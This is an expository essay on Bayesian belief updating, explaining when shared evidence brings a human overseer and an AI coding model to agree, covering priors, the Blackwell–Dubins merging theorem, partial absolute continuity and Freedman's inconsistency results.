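# When Shared Evidence Does Not Bring a Human Overseer and an AI Model to Agree

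## Priors, evidence and what it means for a model to have beliefs

In AI safety, an overseer is a person who judges a model's work or conduct and uses that judgment to correct it. An overseer and a model can disagree about matters of fact, and the obvious remedy is to show both the same evidence. Bayesian epistemology, the study of how degrees of belief ought to change with evidence, is a standard framework for studying when that works. Its norms concern people and idealised reasoners, and applying them to language models takes some care because it is less clear what counts as a belief for a model.

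Suppose a coding model writes a fix for a program that crashes now and then, and the fix passes all five tests run against it. The overseer and the model have seen the same evidence, including the full log, yet the model puts the probability that the fix works at practically 100%, while the overseer puts it at about 91% and holds back the release. Both may have reasoned well, because the whole difference can come from what each believed before the first test ran.

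### The arithmetic of shared evidence

A party's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before seeing a body of evidence, and its posterior is the set it holds afterwards. The likelihood, which connects the two, is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. It is easy to confuse with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls "likelihood" an "unfortunate, but now unavoidable, choice of terminology".

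Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Writing H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, the rule is a single multiplication:

P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)]

The left side is the posterior odds and the first bracket is the prior odds. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false.

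Suppose that each test passes 80% of the time if the fix works and 20% of the time if it does not, since the crash is intermittent and a bad fix will sometimes pass. One pass then favours "it works" by 4 to 1. Suppose also that the tests are independent, so that someone who already knew whether the fix worked would learn nothing about one test from the result of another. The ratios then multiply, and five passes favour "it works" by 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1,024 to 1.

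The overseer has watched many such fixes fail and starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The model starts at 99%, or 99 to 1. After five passes, the overseer is at 1,024 to 99, about 91%, and the model is at 101,376 to 1.

| Tests passed | Overseer's probability | Model's probability | Gap (percentage points) | Model's odds divided by overseer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 99.0% | 98.0 | 9,801 |
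| 1 | 3.9% | 99.75% | 95.9 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 39.3% | 99.98% | 60.7 | 9,801 |
| 5 | 91.2% | 99.999% | 8.8 | 9,801 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 99.999999% | 0.01 | 9,801 |

The ratio between the two parties' odds, shown in the last column, stays at 9,801 because every test multiplies both parties' odds by the same number. The gap between their probabilities still shrinks, because probabilities cannot exceed 1 and both are close to 1 once each party's odds reach many thousands to one. Evidence "washes out" a prior in the sense that the difference the prior makes to the posterior probability goes to zero.

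For many purposes only the probability matters, and after ten tests the overseer and the model agree on it. But after five tests, the overseer still assigns about a 9% chance to the fix failing, while the model assigns about one in 100,000. If a failure would cost a million dollars, the expected loss from releasing the fix is roughly $88,000 by the overseer's estimate and $10 by the model's. How much evidence is enough therefore depends on the stakes as well as the priors.

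Differences in priors wash out only under certain conditions. A party that gives a hypothesis a prior of exactly zero will keep it at zero, since zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. *Essays on Learning and Induction* therefore limits the general result to Bayesians who assign probability zero to the same events. Two such Bayesians are each certain that shared information will bring their posteriors together, and theorems on the merging of opinions make this precise. The example also assumed that both parties accept the likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. According to the encyclopedia entry, when people agree on the likelihoods, any remaining dispute about what a result shows comes from their prior probabilities.

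Bayes' rule does not settle which of the two started with the wrong prior. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a long-standing split over it. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior whose probabilities are consistent with one another, so they accept both 1% and 99%. Objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, which for them roughly means spreading belief evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Economists often avoid the question by assuming a common prior, meaning that everyone begins with the same probabilities and differs only in what they have observed since. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) makes this assumption when setting out the basic model of knowledge. Under it, the dispute over the fix could not arise, because both parties have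 observed the same thing, but the assumption may not be fair for a person and a language model.

### What a model's belief amounts to

So far we have assumed that the model has a probability, as the overseer does. One way to justify this is to use a minimal definition of belief. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), a study of flattery by chatbots, uses "belief" for the probability estimates that a model gives when asked, without assuming that an inner state lies behind them. The study asks the model separately for the prior, for the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and for the posterior, then checks whether the posterior follows from the other answers. A model that gave 99%, 80% and 20% for the fix should give a posterior of about 99.75% after one pass. If it gives 90%, its answers are inconsistent, whatever the truth about the fix.

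That definition does not settle whether the numbers are related to how the model acts. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by asking each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred one hidden number per case, the model's degree of belief, from some of its answers and used that number to predict the rest.

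This worked well for highly capable models. The predictions put the held-out answers in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, and for the best models one plain request for a probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of answers. Weaker models were less coherent, and their decisions shifted when the same choice was framed as a bet. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the models believe anything. For an overseer who wants to know what a model will do, the predictive sense of "belief" is probably enough.

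It can be unclear whether a belief belongs to a model or to a single run of it. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, reason about the same case several times, then sampled several probability estimates from each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. Two runs of one model on the same test log can therefore produce noticeably different estimates, and the overseer deals with one run at a time.

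### Three things called a model's prior

A model asked about the fix before any test has run will give a number. This stated prior is the easiest of the three to obtain, but the wording of the question can change it. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) asked models for a best guess and a margin of uncertainty on each factor in several medical prediction tasks, using 100 different descriptions of each task and pooling the answers. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) suggests that this precaution is sensible. It kept the data fixed and changed only the verbal description in the prompt. The models' predictions moved towards the kind of curve behind a few data points when the prompt described it correctly, and away from it when the description was wrong.

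Training also leaves a model with expectations that show up in its predictions even when no one asks about them. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 variants of prompts like "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Every model leaned towards heads. Models without instruction training still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80% when the prompt described a coin with a different bias, but their predictions shifted when the prompt listed actual flips. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) finds that when the context offers very little information, models fall back on how frequent each word was in the training text.

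A method that psychologists first used on people can elicit a model's priors on richer questions. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) fed each of a model's inferences into the next, forming a chain that eventually samples from the model's prior. The priors they elicited from GPT-4 about causes, proportions and everyday quantities were qualitatively similar to human ones.

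Machine-learning theorists also use "prior" for the tendency of a network and its learning procedure, before any training data arrives, to favor some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) traces this prior to the network's architecture. The 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, defines it as the probability that a network with randomly chosen parameters computes a given function. To measure it, the researchers used networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, which allow 128 input patterns and about 3 × 10^38 possible functions, or rules for answering those patterns. They drew random parameters 100 million times and recorded which rule each untrained network computed. The probability of a rule fell exponentially as its complexity increased.

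This preference affects how well a network predicts answers it was not trained on. If a network has been trained on the right answers for 64 of the 128 patterns, about 2 × 10^19 rules still fit those answers perfectly, and a learner with no preference among these rules does no better than chance on the other 64 patterns. The networks with the strong bias towards simplicity did much better when the true rule was simple, but lost the advantage when it was very complex.

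Nobody can make such a count for a large language model. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) still lists characterising these preferences as a task for future research, and observes that people mostly match them to data by trial and error. There is some reason to think that evidence can override them. In discussing language learning, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) likens the biases of large networks more to soft Bayesian priors than to hard limits on what a network can consider. Enough evidence can outweigh a soft prior, but not a hard limit, which acts like a prior probability of zero.

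The three kinds of prior can differ within one model. The learning method's preference operates during training. Training leaves behind, loosely speaking, a posterior, which then serves as the prior for whatever arrives in the prompt. The stated number is the model's answer to a question about probabilities, and a model can answer such a question without drawing on the expectations that govern its other predictions. Capstick and colleagues compared the last two in GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model. They fitted simple linear formulas to its predictions to recover its implicit prior, and on all five medical datasets this differed from the prior it gave when asked. The implicit prior was often close to zero, as though the model had medical knowledge that it did not use when predicting.

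Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, found a similar split in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. A record of 64 coin tosses shifted the model's prediction of the next toss but barely changed its explicit estimate of the coin. When the prompt stated the rate instead, the estimate changed but the prediction did not. The estimate and the prediction were closer together in larger models.

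Even when a model's answers all match, an overseer who knows only the model's probability estimate doesn't know how much evidence it would take to change it, and this matters for agreement. Li and colleagues give the textbook example of a coin. Someone who began with no view about the coin and has seen one head in two tosses expects heads with probability 0.5, and so does someone who began the same way and has seen twenty heads in forty. If both then see one more head, the first person's estimate rises to 0.6 and the second's to about 0.51.

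### Where an overseer and a model can part

The priors in the example were 1% and 99%, and everything else was the same for both parties. In practice, other things can differ too.

The overseer and the model may disagree about the likelihoods. Suppose the overseer notices that all five tests exercise the same few lines of code, so if one passes, the others will too. Five passes are then no stronger evidence than one, and the overseer's posterior from the same log is 3.9% instead of 91%.

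The overseer and the model may also be considering different hypotheses. The overseer may have thought of a third possibility, that the fix only hides the crash while the test suite is running. Passing tests are equally probable whether the fix is sound or hides the crash, so no number of them can distinguish the two. Anyone who thought "the fix is sound" twice as probable as "the fix hides the crash" will still think so after a thousand passes. A hypothesis is identified if enough data would distinguish it from every rival under consideration, so "the fix is sound" is not identified with these tests. If the model considers only "sound" and "no effect" when the fix actually hides the crash, its set of hypotheses is misspecified, meaning that it leaves out the true one. Each further pass then makes the model more confident that the fix is sound, which is false.

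Finally, the parties may update their beliefs by different procedures, and one or both may depart from Bayes' rule. An overseer may dismiss results that contradict an earlier judgment. Li and colleagues found that most of the models they tested responded differently to the same new tosses depending on whether the prompt gave the earlier tosses as a list or as a total.

An overseer should care whether a disagreement comes from the priors, the likelihoods, the hypotheses or the updating procedure. Another batch of passing tests will shrink a gap that comes from priors alone, but it may leave a gap that comes from any of the other three unchanged, or widen it.

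## The case that enough shared evidence brings agreement

Subjective Bayesians let scientists choose their own priors, which can make their conclusions look like personal opinion. The usual reply is that evidence makes the starting points irrelevant. In *Bayesian statistical inference for psychological research*, Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963) defined probability as a measure of the opinions of ideally consistent people. This definition does not make probability objective, but they thought that data draws different opinions together, and that this is "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'". Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, quote this line as typical of a view that they go on to criticise. If evidence brings two scientists to agree in this way, it should do the same for an overseer and a model.

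*Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2018) traces the idea back at least to the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti in 1937. De Finetti considered only data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin. Leonard Savage took the idea up in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the first general theorem in 1962. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) summarizes their result as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir (1982) proved a version for probabilities attached to the sentences of a formal language.

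### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Suppose an overseer and a model watch an endless series of software fixes, each of which works or fails. Let P be the overseer's prior over all the ways the series could go, and Q the model's. To state the theorem, we need a measure of how far apart P and Q are and a precise definition of "not too opinionated".

The measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two parties give to any one event:

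d(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

The distance is 0 when the parties agree about everything and 1 when they disagree as much as possible. Because it measures their largest disagreement on any question, a distance of 0.01 means that their probabilities differ by at most one percentage point on every question that could be asked about the series.

The formal version of "not too opinionated" is absolute continuity. The overseer's prior P is absolutely continuous with respect to the model's prior Q if P gives probability zero to everything that Q does. This means the model has not ruled out anything the overseer thinks possible. The condition is much weaker than requiring similar priors. Nielsen and Stewart point out that it allows probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for the same event, but not one in a million and zero.

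The theorem concerns parties who update by Bayes' rule on evidence that is shared, increasing and complete. Evidence is shared if both parties observe the same results and the model gave a probability above zero to every result the overseer thought possible, since the model could not update on a result to which it gave zero probability. Evidence is increasing if each observation adds detail to the record and nothing drops out. It is complete if the record eventually settles every event the parties have opinions about. In the earlier example, passing tests could never settle whether the fix was sound or only hid the crash, so the evidence was incomplete and the theorem does not apply to that question.

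Under these conditions, if P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, then with P-probability 1 the total variation distance between the two posteriors goes to zero. This is called the merging of opinions. It also requires that the probabilities be countably additive, an assumption about infinite lists of possibilities discussed below, and that the posteriors be proper probability distributions. Stewart and Nielsen note in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* that the second requirement is met automatically when each observation has finitely many possible results.

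The theorem is strong because it does not require a common prior, a fixed failure rate or independent trials. It still applies if the fixes improve over time or the failures come in clusters. It does require absolute continuity, and that assumption can hardly be weakened. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) proves that merging is essentially impossible without it.

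### Why the theorem holds

The proof tracks a likelihood ratio, Z_n, which is the probability that the overseer's prior gave to the first n results divided by the probability that the model's prior gave to them. The competing hypotheses are the two parties' entire priors.

By the model's reckoning, this ratio is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next result equals its present value. The mathematician Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that cannot fall below zero eventually settles at some limit. Absolute continuity ensures that the limit, Z, captures the entire difference between the two priors, and that the overseer gives probability 1 to Z being above zero. The distance between the posteriors after n results then works out as

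d_n = E_Q[ |Z − Z_n| given the first n results ] / (2 × Z_n)

where E_Q is the model's expectation. The top of the fraction is the distance that the model expects between the present ratio and its final value. If the parties still disagreed about the future, coming results would favour one outlook over the other and the ratio would move. Once the ratio has settled, there is almost no movement left to come, so there can be almost no disagreement either.

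The distance need not shrink with every observation. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture for economists, gives an example with five possible outcomes in which the parties start 0.20 apart. After the first observation, the expected distance rises to 0.23 by one party's calculation and 0.30 by the other's. The second observation brings it to zero.

### Whose probability is 1

If the overseer's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the model's, the overseer assigns probability 1 to their opinions merging, but the model may not. Both do only if absolute continuity holds in both directions, meaning that the two priors give probability zero to the same events.

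An exercise in the QuantEcon lecture shows how lopsided this can be. Suppose the model spreads all its belief evenly over failure rates from 0 to one half, while the overseer spreads belief evenly from 0 to 1. The model then gives merging a probability of 1, but the overseer gives it only one half, because the distance between them will go to 1 if the true rate is above one half.

Even when both parties are sure, "with probability 1" is weaker than "always". It allows exceptions whose total probability is zero, and the actual case can be one of them. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 0.65. A party who spreads belief smoothly over all rates gives that exact number probability zero, so the theorem does not cover it. The gap is harmless here because QuantEcon covers this case with the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which both parties' posteriors approach the same narrow bell curve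 around the observed rate.

### Agreeing with each other and being right

Doob proved a different kind of convergence in 1949, that of a single party to the truth. As evidence accumulates, the party's posterior concentrates on the true value of the quantity it is estimating. This can fail only for a set of values to which its prior gave probability zero. In a related result, a party gives probability 1 to its posterior for an event going to 1 if the event is true and to 0 if it is false, provided that the observations eventually settle whether it is true. Clark Glymour, a philosopher of science, objected in 1980 that this shows only that Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth, not that they will reach it.

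Stewart and Ojea Quintana (2017) observe in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* that Bayesian updating can merge two parties' probabilities, bringing them close together, without taking them to 0 or 1. For example, an overseer and a model can both settle on a 30% chance that the next fix fails, with neither knowing whether it will.

The overseer and the model can also agree and both be wrong. Suppose one fix is released each working day, and every Friday fix fails while all the others work. If both parties assume that the failure rate is the same every day, their estimates will approach 20% as they see more releases. They will agree more and more closely on a forecast that is badly off every day, since the true rate is 100% on Fridays and 0% on the other four days.

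Vovk's own theorem links agreement to accuracy without relying on either party's prior. Two forecasters announce probabilities for each coming result, and a separate sceptic bets against each forecaster at that forecaster's odds. Each sceptic starts with one unit of money and never risks more than he has. Vovk shows that the sceptics can coordinate their bets so that, if the forecasts differ by an infinite amount in total, at least one sceptic becomes infinitely rich. The theorem requires that the second forecaster never give probability zero to a result that the first thinks possible.

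The bets work quickly when the forecasts are far apart. Suppose one forecaster repeatedly gives failure a 10% chance and the other gives it 90%. With Vovk's strategy, each result multiplies one sceptic's money by 5 and the other's by 5/9. After ten results, at least one sceptic has multiplied his stake by 165 or more, whatever the results were. Lasting disagreement about the next result therefore suggests that at least one party is forecasting badly, though it does not identify which one when both are under suspicion.

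### How much evidence it takes

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem gives no rate of convergence, but a simple example does. Suppose each fix fails with the same unknown probability, and each party has a Beta prior over that probability. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has mean *a*/(*a* + *b*) and is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* failures and *b* successes. After *k* failures in *n* trials, the mean becomes (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

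Suppose the model's prior for the rate at which fixes fail is Beta(1, 9), which has mean 0.1, and the overseer's is Beta(9, 1), which has mean 0.9. After n shared trials with k failures, the model's probability that the next fix will fail is (1 + k)/(n + 10), and the overseer's is (9 + k)/(n + 10). The difference is 8/(n + 10), regardless of which fixes failed. It falls to 0.1 after 70 trials and to 0.01 after 790.

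The total variation distance falls much more slowly:

| Trials | Difference in means | Total variation distance if half fail | Total variation distance if about 1 in 100 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| 70 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 790 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 7,990 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

After 790 trials of which half failed, the parties' probabilities that the next fix will fail are within one percentage point of each other. But the model gives a 61% probability that fewer than half of all fixes will fail in the long run, while the overseer gives 39%. QuantEcon's approximation for the distance, adapted to these priors, is 8/√(2πn × r(1 − r)), where n is the number of trials and r is the failure rate. Halving the distance therefore takes about four times as many trials. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 4,000 trials when half of the fixes fail and about 100,000 when one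 in a hundred does.

Rare failures slow merging because most trials then provide little evidence about what divides the parties. After 790 successes in a row, the model expects one failure in 800 fixes and the overseer expects nine. The means differ by only 0.01, but the overseer's estimate is nine times the model's. After k failures, the ratio of the overseer's estimate to the model's is (9 + k)/(1 + k), regardless of the number of trials. It takes 79 failures to bring the estimates within 10% of each other.

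QuantEcon found the same pattern in 80 simulated series with priors slightly different from the earlier ones. One party started with Beta(1, 8) and the other with Beta(8, 1), and each series' true rate was drawn from Beta(1, 8). After 2,000 observations, the distance was below 0.30 in 68% of the series. In the five slowest series, the true rate was below 0.004. The party that first expected a high rate had given such low rates almost no probability, so it needed many observations to move its belief there.

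Weak data also slows agreement. In the earlier example, a good fix passed 80% of the time and a bad one 20%. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 1,024 to 1 then requires five more passes than failures, which takes about eight tests on average if the fix works. If the figures are instead 55% and 45%, each pass multiplies the odds by only 1.22, and reaching the same ratio requires about 35 more passes than failures, or about 345 tests. Firm priors have a similar effect. With Beta(10, 90) and Beta(90, 10) priors, the means are again 0.1 and 0.9, but bringing them within 0.01 of each other takes 7,900 trials instead of 790.

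### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Bayes' rule in its usual form treats each observation as certain. But a log may be corrupted, so that the overseer and the model both think it 90% probable that a test passed. Under a rule named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, each party works out what it would believe after a pass and after a failure, then averages the two with weights of 90% and 10%. With the original test and priors, the overseer's probability that the fix works rises from 1% to 3.5%, and the model's rises from 99% to 99.4%.

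Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, extended the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to updates of this kind when the evidence is uncertain but "solid". Stewart and Nielsen set out the conditions. The parties must end each update with the same probabilities for the possible results, as they do with the 90% here. Events that were very improbable under the prior must stay improbable throughout, and each party's future probability for a result must on average equal its present one. Absolute continuity is still necessary. Under these conditions the parties' opinions merge, but they may settle on a shared probability, such as 80%, without ever reaching certainty.

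Huttegger found that merging generally fails when the evidence is "fluid". One kind of fluid evidence determines how much a party's odds change, but not their final value. For example, a smudged log might double each party's odds that the test passed. If the overseer began at 1 to 1 and the model at 10 to 1, they finish at 2 to 1 and 20 to 1, so they still disagree about how probable it is that the log records a pass.

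### Opinions that are only finitely additive

Savage's axioms for rational preference are too weak to support this argument. They require probabilities to be only finitely additive, which means that the probability that one of a finite list of mutually exclusive possibilities occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Blackwell and Dubins also needed countable additivity, which extends the rule to infinite lists. Pomatto and colleagues show that without it, two parties can satisfy Savage's axioms, have compatible priors and still disagree forever.

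Their example can be restated in terms of failing fixes. The model is certain that failures will continue forever. The overseer gives this a probability of one half, and otherwise expects failures to stop for good at some point, but gives each particular stopping point a probability of zero. This opinion violates countable additivity, under which infinitely many zeros add up to zero, but finite additivity allows it. However long the record grows, the overseer treats any stopping point as still to come, so the record is never evidence for or against there being one. The model's probability that failures will continue forever therefore stays at 1, and the overseer's stays at one half.

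This is a real gap in the argument for anyone who relies on Savage's axioms alone, but it matters little for oversight. In the example, the overseer and the model give the same probability to every finite sequence of results. They disagree only about what happens over an infinite future, which doesn't affect any decision about the next million fixes. Some opinions that are only finitely additive also merge.

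### What the theorem would guarantee an overseer and a model

If all the conditions held, the overseer would not need to know or correct the model's prior. The two could start from different priors and read the same log, and each would be sure that their beliefs would eventually become as close as anyone cared to specify. They would come to agree on every question that the log could eventually settle, including how often the model's work fails and under what circumstances. Any remaining dispute would mean only that the log was still too short, and more testing would always be the remedy.

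The guarantee would also extend beyond two parties. Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld proved in 1990 that the members of any finite group who agree on which events have probability zero will come to agree as they share more evidence, as will anyone whose prior is a weighted average of theirs. Stewart and Nielsen extended this result to uncertain evidence under Huttegger's conditions. A team of overseers could therefore work with several models and expect them all to reach a shared view.

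None of this guarantees agreement by any particular time, and agreement could take longest on the failures that matter most. Suppose a model causes a serious accident once in 100,000 uses, and the overseer and the model start with the Beta priors above. They would need about 79 accidents, over roughly eight million uses, before their estimates of the accident rate came within 10% of each other.

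## The case that ruling out different hypotheses keeps parties apart

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires absolute continuity, meaning that the model must not rule out anything the overseer thinks possible. Critics object that this condition is stronger than it sounds, because over an endless series of results it assumes much of the agreement that the theorem is supposed to prove.

### How much absolute continuity assumes

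The economists Ronald Miller and Chris Sanchirico argued this with a new proof of the theorem in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (1996). They start with two parties whose forecasts keep differing by at least some fixed amount. Each time the forecasts differ by that much, the parties can make a bet that both expect to win.

Suppose the overseer is certain that fixes fail independently at a rate of 50%, and the model is certain that the rate is 60%. They bet on each fix. The model pays the overseer $11 if the fix works, and the overseer pays the model $9 if it fails. Each party expects to gain $1 per bet. By the law of large numbers, the overseer is certain that its long-run average will be a gain of $1 per bet, while the model is certain that the overseer's will be a loss of $1. Each gives probability zero to an outcome the other is certain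 of, so absolute continuity fails.

Miller and Sanchirico show how to build such bets from any lasting disagreement about the future. Two parties who satisfy absolute continuity in both directions must therefore agree beforehand about every long-run average that either is certain of. Miller and Sanchirico consider this condition "the economic and behavioral equivalent of convergence" unless someone can say independently what it means for behaviour.

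Seeming open-minded is not enough to satisfy the condition. A party that gives the same probability to each of the 1,024 possible records of success and failure over ten fixes has ruled none of them out. But its probabilities are those of someone who is certain that every fix has an independent 50% chance of failing. After nine failures in a row, it still gives the tenth fix a 50% chance of failing. Over an infinite series, it gives probability zero to every long-run failure rate except one half.

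### The Consensus-or-Polarization Law

Nielsen and Stewart worked out what happens when absolute continuity holds only in part. They kept the theorem's other conditions, so one party still cannot rule out a finite record that the other thinks possible. They relaxed absolute continuity only for events that no finite record can settle, such as a pattern repeating forever.

Call one party's prior P and the other's Q. A standard theorem of measure theory splits P into two parts:

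P = δ × Pᵃ + (1 − δ) × Pˢ

Here Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, while Pˢ assigns probability 1 to some event that has probability 0 under Q. The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures the degree to which P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. By the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law, the two opinions merge with probability δ under P, and the total variation distance between them goes to 1 with probability 1 − δ under P.

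The proof treats P as drawing the series from Pᵃ with probability δ and from Pˢ otherwise. If the series comes from Pᵃ, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. If it comes from Pˢ, some event that is certain under Pˢ has probability zero under Q, and no evidence can raise that probability. A party that meets the law's conditions cannot coherently give any positive probability to any third outcome, such as the distance settling at 0.6 or swinging back and forth forever.

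So if δ is below 1, a party must assign some probability to lasting disagreement, even if both sides update perfectly. Nielsen and Stewart argue against avoiding this by requiring rational parties to satisfy absolute continuity. Their reason is that the condition compares one prior with another, so the requirement would have to specify which prior to compare with, and nobody has a principled way to choose one.

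### A pattern only one party considers

The team in this example again releases one fix each working day. The overseer is sure that failures are independent and considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The model gives a 10% probability to a pattern in which every Friday fix fails and all the others work, forever. It gives the other 90% to exactly what the overseer believes.

The overseer gives the endless Friday pattern probability zero, because under any fixed rate the chance of matching it approaches zero as the weeks pass. The model's δ is therefore 0.9. It assigns a 90% probability to agreeing with the overseer and a 10% probability to ending up in near-total disagreement. The overseer's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the model's, so the overseer assigns agreement a probability of 1.

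If any result breaks the pattern, the model drops it and the two parties' probabilities become identical at once. But if the pattern holds, they move apart quickly:

| Weeks that fit the pattern | Total variation distance | Model's probability that next week fits | Overseer's probability that next week fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 13% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 78% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 98% | 6.8% |
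| 4 | 0.9999 | 99.99% | 7.4% |

The distance equals the model's probability for the pattern. After one week, the data are 30 times more probable under the pattern than under the overseer's view, and after four weeks, about 100,000 times. The overseer learns from the same weeks only that about one fix in five fails. However long the pattern continues, the overseer never gives the next week more than an 8.2% chance of fitting it, which is the probability of four successes and then a failure when one fix in five fails.

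An overseer who had given the pattern a prior probability of one in a million would have reached 58% after five weeks and 95% after six. Even an overseer who started at one in 10^30 would pass 50% in about half a year, so the disagreement is permanent only because the actual overseer's prior is zero.

This disagreement affects decisions because the parties make very different forecasts for next week. In other cases, total variation distance can exaggerate a disagreement. Suppose the overseer were certain that the failure rate is 50% and the model were certain that it is 50.1%. The distance between them would always be 1 because each is certain of a different long-run average, but their forecasts for the next fix would differ by only 0.1 percentage points. A distance near 1 may therefore not matter to an overseer who cares only about the next few results.

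### How common merging is

In *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997), Miller and Sanchirico examine how common such failures are by asking how often two randomly drawn priors merge. They treat a prior as a list of forecasts, one for the next result after every possible finite record. Bayes' rule ties these forecasts to the prior, but it does not require forecasts after different records to resemble one another.

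The theorem covers priors that give every finite record a positive probability, and it requires one of two conditions along each possible series of results. The first is that the randomly drawn forecasts do not concentrate on particular values as the record grows. At infinitely many points in the series, the largest chance of a forecast landing in any one narrow band must become negligible as the band narrows. The second is that forecasts far apart in the series are nearly independent draws and keep varying from one draw to another.

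Under these conditions, two independently drawn priors have no chance of merging, even in the weak sense of coming to agree about the next result. With probability 1, each party is also certain of something to which the other gives probability zero. For example, suppose each party's forecast of failure after every possible record is either 1/3 or 2/3, chosen by a separate coin toss. The two forecasts will then differ about half the time, however long the record grows.

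The result shows that agreement requires structure in the priors, but real parties may well have that structure. The theorem does not cover the Beta priors in the previous section, because after a long record every party with such a prior forecasts close to the observed failure rate, so the forecasts cluster around one value. A party in the coin-toss example, by contrast, learns nothing from experience, which is a poor description of a person or a trained network. Miller and Sanchirico themselves want assumptions about beliefs to rest on evidence about how people behave. In their earlier paper, they accept absolute continuity as reasonable when both parties treat the observations as independent draws from one distribution with finitely many unknown parameters.

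### Priors that surround the truth and miss it

A party whose prior leads it to the truth will agree with others who learn the truth. The statistician David Freedman showed that a prior can fail to do this even when it seems to leave room for the truth. Diaconis and Freedman's *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (1986) explains that when each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, as with a fix that works or fails, independent observations lead the posterior to the true probabilities as long as the prior does not exclude them. This is not guaranteed when there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

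Suppose the parties record how many fixes the team releases before each failure, which could be any whole number. In 1963, Freedman considered data of this kind whose true distribution was geometric with parameter 1/4. A geometric distribution describes waiting times when the failure rate is fixed. He constructed a prior that gave positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, however small, yet the posterior converged to a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

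Very rare outcomes cause the problem. A hypothesis can match the truth closely for waits of up to 1,000 fixes and still be badly wrong about longer ones. It is close to the truth by the usual measure, but a single very long wait can be strong evidence against it. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, note that Freedman's prior gave the true distribution probability zero, although it gave positive probability to distributions close to it.

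The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a better measure of closeness for this purpose. It is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the truth and a hypothesis, over data generated by the truth, so it measures how fast evidence builds up against the hypothesis. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) reports that Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1964 that, for independent observations from one distribution, the posterior concentrates around the truth if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth defined by this divergence.

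In 1965 Freedman also showed that, with infinitely many outcomes, the combinations of prior and truth for which beliefs converge on the truth are the exception. They form a set of "first category", the topological counterpart of a set with probability zero. Diaconis and Freedman report the usual Bayesian response, that nobody would use the priors that fail, and answer it with priors that practising statisticians had proposed. In one example, a statistician estimates a quantity from measurements whose errors have an unknown distribution that is symmetric around zero. For certain error distributions with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate keeps jumping between a value above the truth and one equally far below it, whereas the ordinary average of the measurements would converge on the true value.

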